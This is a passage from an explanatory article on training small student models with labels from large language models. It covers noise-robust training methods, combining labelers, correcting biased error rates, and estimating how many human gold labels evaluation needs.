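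Some lists of candidate labels don't include the correct one. If the student's top prediction is not on the list, the program leaves the text out of training. If the student later becomes very confident in that prediction, the program uses it as the label. The program also selects the texts in each class that the student fits best and shifts probability in their targets toward the leading candidate.

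Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment on question types with three labelers. They compared their student with one trained on single labels through FreeAL, an earlier method also designed to limit the harm from wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

| Labeler | Labeler itself | Student, single labels | Student, candidate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 82.7% | 85.6% |
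| GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |

On classifying question types, candidate labels helped with every labeler, and with GPT-4o the student came close to the 97.8% it reached with human labels. This was the most favorable of the six tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the labeler, the gain over FreeAL averaged 1.7 points across all six tasks and was less than 1 point on three of them. On banking requests, which have 77 classes, the student reached 76.0% with candidate labels and 93.3% with human labels.

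Most of the benefit comes from updating the targets. A student trained on equal probabilities throughout reached 71.4% accuracy on banking requests, below the 72.4% from ordinary training on single labels. The method also needs some labeled texts, because Xia and colleagues chose its settings on each dataset's validation set.

Asking an LLM for a list of candidate labels works better than asking it the same question many times. One list from GPT-3.5 included the right question type 89% of the time, compared with 84% for forty separate answers. The student trained on the lists was 87.8% accurate, compared with 82.3% for the student trained on the repeated answers. Candidate lists can also correct some systematic errors that averaging can't. If an LLM keeps giving the same wrong label, repeating the question rarely produces the right one, but the LLM may still include it when asked for alternatives.

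Lists of possible labels are less useful for yes-or-no tasks. A list with both labels gives no information about which one is right, so the student has to learn how to label that text from other texts alone. And if the LLM wrongly assigns high confidence to "complaint" for every refund question, it will list only that label, and the student can inherit the error.

### Missed and invented entities

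The methods described so far change the labels before or during training. Another approach keeps the LLM's labels but ignores those that look wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues' version for named entities treats missed entities separately from other errors.

During training, the program compares the student's current prediction for each token with the LLM's label. If they agree, the token counts as usual. If they disagree, the token counts only if the student's confidence, meaning the probability of its top prediction, is above a threshold. The published formula therefore keeps the labels that the student confidently disagrees with, even though a confident student seems more likely to be right.

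The program sets the threshold without gold labels. It models the confidence scores as two overlapping groups, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, and fits a curve to each. The threshold is the score at which a token is equally likely to belong to either group. The program recalculates it three times during training.

One version of the rule targets missed entities and applies only where the LLM marked no entity and the student predicts one. Another version targets invented entities and wrong types, and applies only where the LLM marked an entity and the student predicts something else. The table shows DistilBERT's F1, averaged over three sets of LLM labels for each dataset.

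| Dataset | Ordinary training | One mask for all errors | Mask for missed entities | Mask for entity errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The best mask for each dataset raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points. On Wikigold, the best was a narrower mask for invented entities only, which reached an F1 of 63.5. These gains are slightly optimistic because the best mask was chosen after seeing the test results. They are also small compared with the 9 to 17 points that XLM-RoBERTa gained from human labels on the same datasets.

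A single mask for all errors did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. Most tokens don't belong to any entity, and the student's confidence on these differs from its confidence on entity tokens, so a shared threshold removes many correct labels and keeps many wrong ones. Using both masks together, each with its own threshold, also failed. This removed more than twice as many tokens as using the masks separately, which left the student too little to learn from.

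Choosing a mask requires some knowledge of the labeler's errors. In 9 of the 12 sets of labels, the best mask targeted the most common type of error. The largest gain, from 60.2 to 64.8, came on a set of Wikigold labels where 64% of the errors were invented entities. The wrong mask can hurt performance, as the mask for entity errors did on OntoNotes. When the main error is unknown, Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the mask for missed entities, which never lowered a dataset's average by more than 0.2 points.

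They also tested how well masking could work with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong. On NoiseBench, masking every mislabeled token brought the student close to its score with fully correct labels. This suggests that wrong labels harm the student much more than losing training data does.

A more realistic version left out a wrong token only when the student's prediction differed from its label, and this helped less. Once a student has learned a wrong label, its prediction matches the LLM's, so comparing the two can't reveal the error. Any method that depends on such differences has this limit and will probably do little against mistakes that follow a simple rule, because the student learns those early.

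### Combining labelers from different families

A majority vote among labelers from different developers can remove errors that most of them don't share. If three labelers each get 10% of texts wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three are wrong on the same 7% of texts, voting can't bring the error rate below 7%.

*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a vote improves the student. Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B classified sentences in 50 research papers by whether they made a claim about a method, dataset or task. The researchers trained students on the majority labels for some papers and tested them on 294 expert-labeled sentences from other papers.

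Students trained on one labeler's labels copied its tendency to flag too much or too little. Of the 113 sentences that made a claim, the student trained on Gemma's labels found about 107 and raised about 30 false alarms (precision 0.78, recall 0.95). The student trained on Qwen's labels found about 80 and raised about 4 false alarms (precision 0.95, recall 0.71). The student trained on the majority labels reached an F1 score of 0.877, compared with 0.853 for Gemma's student and 0.812 for Qwen's.

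The vote worked well here because Gemma and Qwen erred in opposite directions. Adjusting the threshold of a student trained on a single labeler might achieve part of the same gain, but the comparison doesn't test this. The improvement over the student trained on Gemma's labels is small for a test set with 113 positives. When Verma and colleagues scored the labelers themselves, the majority vote's F1 of 0.864 was statistically indistinguishable from Gemma's.

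Voting helps less when the labelers are biased in the same direction. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models label about 240,000 web texts as hateful or neutral. They combined the labels in three ways, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on each combined set, and measured F1 over 16 test sets.

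| Training labels | Texts marked hateful | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | – | 54.8 |
| Vote (hateful if at least two of four agree) | 4,717 | 56.5 |
| Average of the four probabilities | 3,994 | 56.9 |
| Learned combination | 3,122 | 63.1 |
| Human labels and learned combination | – | 65.4 |

The learned combination was a small classifier that predicted human labels from the four models' probabilities. It could learn which models to trust and how high their probabilities should be before a text counts as hateful. Dang and colleagues argue that voting and averaging do worse because they treat all labelers equally, which amplifies any bias the labelers share. The learned combination marked a third fewer texts as hateful than the vote, which suggests that the four models together flagged too many.

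However, besides combining families, the learned combination had the advantage of using seven human-labeled datasets. The comparison also included no student trained on a single LLM's labels, so it can't show that four labelers were better than the best one. With a much larger student, Qwen2.5-14B, adding the combined labels to human ones raised F1 only from 76.1 to 76.7.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) offers some support for mixing model families, though its evidence covers only the labels, not students trained on them. It compares LLM labels for harmful election posts with the majority view of human annotators. Votes among three LLMs generally agreed better with the human view than single LLMs did, particularly when the models came from different families. In four of the five categories, the best trio had one model each from the Llama, GPT and Gemini families.

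A stricter approach is to keep only the labels on which all the LLMs agree. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained models to find relevant accounting rules, using either 4,930 examples on which three LLMs agreed or 1,616 human-labeled examples. The LLM labels gave better results on rules unseen in training, and the human labels did better on rules the models had seen. None of the differences was clear, because the confidence intervals overlapped and the test had only 25 unseen rules. Unanimous LLM labels may therefore be a reasonable substitute when human labels are scarce, but they leave out the disputed cases, from which a student could learn the boundary between classes.

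### Errors that a program can detect

Some labels make claims that a program can check against the input. Such checks remove even confident and repeated mistakes without human labeling. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) used them for a chess model that follows written descriptions of a playing style. Gemma-4-31B wrote five descriptions of how one side had played in each of about 3 million cases, using the moves and a list of measured facts, such as whether the player had castled. A 1-billion-parameter student learned to write such descriptions for the remaining games.

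A simple program then checked the descriptions for five kinds of false claim, such as a sacrifice the player had not made or an early exchange of queens when both queens had stayed on the board.

The student made errors at almost the same rate as its labeler. The program found a contradiction in 4.7% of Gemma's descriptions and in 4.5% of the descriptions by the student trained on all of them. Badanin then removed every set of five descriptions that contained a contradiction and trained the student again, and its contradiction rate fell to 0.5%. The removal did no visible harm, since 80% of the sets, or 2.4 million, remained.

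Badanin also ran the check on the finished labels and had the student rewrite any description that failed. After five rounds, only 4,868 of about 150 million descriptions still failed.

These rates cover only the five kinds of claim that the program could recognize, so the student may still make false claims of other kinds. The same program both cleaned the training data and scored the result. When it cleaned labels from a second LLM, Apertus, only 42% of the sets passed, and adding them to Gemma's did not detectably improve how well the measured facts supported the student's claims. Badanin attributes this to Apertus also inventing events that the five rules didn't cover.

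In text classification, a program can check whether a marked name occurs in the text or whether a credit card number has a valid check digit, but not whether a polite question about a refund is a complaint. For errors of that last kind, a developer still needs human labels or a clearer prompt.

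## How should a labeler be chosen and its student tested?

A developer without gold labels may test a student on texts labeled by the same LLM that labeled its training data. The score then measures fidelity, meaning how closely the student matches the labeler, rather than accuracy, so it can be excellent even when the labeler is very poor.

### Test sets with the labeler's own labels

The clearest demonstration is a vision study. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (Lewis and Fu, 2026) trained small models to predict which point in a video frame a person is looking at. It compared labels from eleven sources, keeping the student and the 361,045 training examples the same. One source was InternVL3, a general model that accepts images and text. Another ignored the person's gaze and always gave the position of someone else's face. The table shows the average distance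 between the predicted and labeled points on validation clips, with the frame's width and height each scaled to 1.

| Source of the training labels | Error on the student's own label source | Error on human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Position of another face | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3 | 0.172 | 0.325 |

The last two students score better than the one trained on human annotation when each is tested on its own label source, because their labels were easier to predict. But those labels were wrong, and the two students score much worse when tested on human annotation. They even do worse than always guessing the center of the frame, which has an error of 0.264 on these clips.

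Some researchers test on LLM labels and then correct the score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports accuracies measured on labels from the LLM Nemotron-Super-v1.5, and estimates the accuracy on human labels from how often the two kinds of label agree. For a yes-or-no task, such a correction can be written as

accuracy on human labels = r·s + (1 − r)·(1 − s)

where s is the student's accuracy on the LLM's labels and r is the share of those labels that match human ones. With s = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the estimate is 0.86. The formula assumes that the student departs from the LLM equally often where the LLM is right and where it is wrong. If the student departs from it only where it is wrong, the true accuracy is 0.95, and if only where it is right, 0.85. Finding out which applies takes gold labels for the same texts.

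An LLM can also influence a test set that people label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw an LLM's suggested labels often adopted them but worked no faster. When the researchers scored LLMs against these annotators' labels, F1 on some classes was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The people who label the test set should therefore work without seeing the labeler's or the student's output.

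### Ranking labelers on a small gold sample

Lewis and Fu also tested whether a developer can identify good labelers before training students. They ranked the ten label sources other than human annotation by the error of their labels on 82 annotated validation clips. This ranking closely matched the test-data ranking of the students trained on their labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 for the smaller student and 0.90 for the larger one.

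They then repeated the ranking with fewer clips, drawing 2,000 random samples of each size. The table shows how often the two best sources, both specialist gaze models, ranked highest.

| Clips | Typical number of frames | Samples with the two best sources on top |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,303 | 70% |
| 5 | 2,242 | 83% |
| 10 | 4,813 | 95% |
| 20 | 10,256 | 99% |

Ten clips were usually enough because the two specialists' labels were much more accurate than the others, with errors of 0.090 and 0.103 compared with 0.197 for the next best source. Ten clips were too few to tell which specialist was better, but the smaller students trained on their labels were equally accurate.

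A student's accuracy also depends on more than label error. Human annotation has zero error by definition, yet the larger student had an error of 0.196 when trained on it and 0.187 when trained on labels from Gaze-LLE, one of the specialists. Lewis and Fu found that students could reproduce Gaze-LLE's labels more closely than they could reproduce human annotation. A small gold sample can thus rule out poor labelers, but choosing between two good ones requires training students on the labels from each.

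A labeler can use a shortcut that its average error doesn't reveal. When the prompt included the position of another person's face, InternVL3 returned that position for 93.4% of the test examples that included one. Its labels had an error of 0.149 when the person was looking at someone and 0.403 when the person was looking at an object. On a separate dataset in which everyone was looking at another person, the students trained on face positions were the most accurate.

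A developer can guard against this by keeping possible answers out of the prompt and comparing the labeler with a trivial rule on gold labels. For customer complaints, the rule could be to flag every message that contains "refund". If the LLM scores barely higher than this rule, it may be doing little more than applying it.

Ranking labelers takes fewer gold labels if people mostly label the texts where the candidates disagree, because the other texts can't show which candidate is more accurate. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) starts with the items on which the LLMs agree least, then looks for those that best separate the leading models. Across 23 datasets, it found the best LLM with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method. But precision and recall are distorted when measured on texts chosen this way, and these texts leave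 out the errors that all the candidates share.

### Agreement between labelers

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label can be trusted because several LLMs agree on it, which would be useful when gold labels are scarce. The test used 100 moments from online math tutoring at which a pupil had gone wrong. For each moment, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each chose one of five causes or "not applicable", which meant that the transcript didn't contain enough information. Two people had labeled the same moments and settled their differences by discussion.

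Cohen's kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of LLMs but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each LLM and the human labels. A majority vote of the three LLMs reached 0.57 against the human labels, no better than the best single model. All three LLMs tended to choose "conceptual gap", meaning that the pupil had misunderstood the mathematics. They chose "not applicable" for 9% to 10% of the moments, compared with 21% in the human labels. In one case the recording cut off the pupil's answer mid-calculation, and all three LLMs still chose "conceptual gap".

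The task was also hard for the two human raters, who had a kappa of only 0.59 before their discussion, so the LLMs' scores against the human labels are not unusually low. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the LLMs agreed so much more with each other, or why their errors went in the same direction. The exact values may not apply to ordinary tutoring sessions, because Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many moments from easily confused categories.

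Using better LLMs may not make their agreement more trustworthy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Shared errors also affect significance tests. If three LLMs judge the same 500 answers, a developer might treat the 1,500 votes as independent, although the votes on each answer are closely related. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that in up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, a test that assumed independence found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for correlation did not. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

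### Error rates that differ between groups

Agreement with human labels is better evidence than agreement between LLMs, but it can still mislead when the labels are used to compare groups of texts. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 1.25 million news comments labeled by crowd workers to test whether online discussions become more toxic as replies get deeper. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points per reply level under the human labels but rises by 0.93 points under Claude Haiku 5.5's labels.

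Most of the false rise came from the word "you". Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, these shares were 6% and 10%. Deeper replies address other people more often, so Haiku's false positive rate rose with depth. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with third-person words throughout a sample of the discussions, two thirds of the false rise disappeared. They didn't train students on Haiku's labels, but a student could easily learn this error.

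Choosing the LLM that agreed best with people would have made the false rise larger. Yue and Vance compared seven LLMs after setting each to flag as many comments as the crowd did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest kappa (0.33) but also the largest false rise, at 0.49 points per level. Gemma 3 27B had a lower kappa (0.26), but its trend was indistinguishable from the human one. Adding eight labeled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased its false rise by 0.29 points per level.

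Agreement was still informative when the differences were large. On six of the seven sets of comments in the study, labelers with a higher kappa usually distorted the trend less, and those with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a pattern or created a significant one. On the news comments, every LLM agreed with the crowd less than a single rater did (0.43), and a researcher should already have taken that as a warning. But high agreement does not guarantee an accurate trend. Yue and Vance prove that on these comments, a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

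The standard remedy is to measure the labeler's recall t and false positive rate f on gold labels, then correct the result. If p is the true share of positives, the labeler flags a share f + (t − f)·p of the texts, so

p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

For the customer messages, t = 0.80, f = 0.085 and the share flagged is 0.1565. The formula gives 0.0715 / 0.715 = 0.10, which is correct.

The formula fails when the error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose complaints make up 10% of messages in both January and February, but customers ask more polite questions about refunds in February, which raises the false positive rate f from 0.085 to 0.12. The labeler then flags 18.8% of February messages. With the old value of f, the corrected share is (0.188 − 0.085) / 0.715, or 14.4%. The correction enlarges the false increase from about 3 points in the uncorrected labels to more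 than 4, because it divides the whole difference by t − f.

This happened with Haiku, whose false rise of 0.93 points per level became 2.02 after correction. Yue and Vance also simulated the correction for 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and pattern, using 2,000 gold labels each time. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. In 89% of the combinations, the corrected interval contained it less than 90% of the time, and in at least half of them the interval almost never contained it.

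Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that the correction is also unstable when there are few gold labels. They keep t and f within ranges that the gold labels support. One version, which estimates the rates separately for texts on which the LLM is more or less confident, reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. This version helps when the error rate depends on confidence, but if the error rate depends on reply depth, it needs to be estimated separately at each depth.

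Corrections can also hide real effects. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 LLMs to label texts for 37 social science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. The corrections brought false discoveries down to the intended rate, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the false discovery rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers combined human and LLM labels without correction.

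A direct check is to calculate the false positive rate separately for each group, using only texts that people labeled negative. Yue and Vance did this by reply depth and found that Haiku's rate rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single human rater's rose by 0.01. In their method, people label the comments that most affect the trend and are hardest to predict, and these labels are used to correct a model's predictions for all comments. About 1,000 gold labels were enough to rule out the rise in Haiku's labels, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.

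### The number of gold labels needed

Recall is usually the most expensive measure to estimate because it depends only on the true positives in the test set. If the test has n true positives and the student finds a share R of them, the 95% interval is approximately

R ± 1.96 × √(R × (1 − R) / n)

With n = 100 and R = 0.80, the square root is 0.04, so the interval is 0.80 ± 0.08. If 5% of texts are positive, people must label about 2,000 random texts to find those 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

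| True positives in the test | Margin at a recall of 0.80 | Random texts at 20% prevalence | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 125 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

The same 2,000 texts give better estimates of the other measures. A false positive rate of 0.085 would have a margin of only about 1.3 points, because the sample contains 1,900 negatives. The student would flag about 240 texts with a precision of 0.33, give or take about 6 points. Measuring precision alone takes less labeling, since people only need to label a random sample of the texts that the student flagged.

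The simple formula is unreliable when there are few positives or recall is close to 1. If a student finds all 20 positives in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one alternative Shen and colleagues mention, runs from 0.84 to 1.

Rare positives are hard to find without labeling many texts. If people label only the texts that the labeler flagged, the labeler's recall will always appear to be 1. Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately is valid if each group is weighted by its real size, but missed positives are still rare among the unflagged texts. In the 5% example, 300 unflagged texts would contain about 3 missed positives. By chance there might be only 1, which would give an estimated recall of 0.93, or 6, which would give 0.69.

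Detecting a small difference between two students takes an even larger test set. Suppose one student finds 80 of the 100 positives in a test set and another finds 75. The first finds 10 that the second misses, and the second finds 5 that the first misses. The first student's recall is 5 points higher, but the margin of error is about 7.5 points, so the second student may well be better.

These calculations also assume that the texts are independent, but several messages from one customer are not. In one of Lewis and Fu's experiments, an added component seemed to improve predictions in 50 of 72 runs when they treated every video frame as independent and chose the component's design on the test data. The number fell to 28 when they treated each clip as a single unit and chose the design on separate clips.

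### A procedure for choosing a labeler

The following order puts the cheap checks first.

1. Set the costs of misses and false alarms. Suppose labeler A has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02, while labeler B has 0.95 and 0.10. At 5% prevalence, A misses 10 positives in every 1,000 texts and raises 19 false alarms, and B misses 2.5 and raises 95. A is cheaper if a miss costs less than about ten false alarms, and B is cheaper if it costs more. F1 favors A either way (0.73 compared with 0.49), so it can't replace this decision.

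2. Score each candidate labeler on blind gold labels, separately for each class and important subgroup, such as language, source or text length. Include groups defined by an obvious word, such as "refund" or "you". It also helps to have other people label some of the texts with the LLM's instructions, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*. If they make as many errors as the LLM, the category itself may be unclear, and a better labeler will probably not help much. For ratings on a scale, Xu and colleagues also separate errors of one step from larger ones, since the larger ones more often come from misunderstanding the category.

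3. Train small pilot students on labels from the two or three best candidates. A thousand texts may be enough, the number that Pangakis and Wolken used for each task. Change only the labels, and repeat each training run. Choose each student's threshold on one part of the gold set using the costs from the first step, then compare the students on another part.

4. Read the gold texts that both the labeler and its student got wrong, and look for something they have in common. If a particular word seems to be responsible, change it in a few dozen texts and run both models again, as Yue and Vance did with "you". A pilot student trained on human labels helps show which of the shared errors come from the labeler. If the errors follow a rule, correct the prompt or the labels before labeling the full training set.

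5. Repeat the tests whenever the labeler, its version or the prompt changes. Google is closing Perspective, the tool behind much of the research on online toxicity, at the end of 2026, and studies that replace it with an LLM may find different trends for that reason alone. Keep part of the gold set out of all earlier choices for the final test, because a student selected as the best of several on one set of texts will usually do slightly worse on new ones. Add recent texts as well, since a change in what people write can alter the error rates even if the models stay the same.
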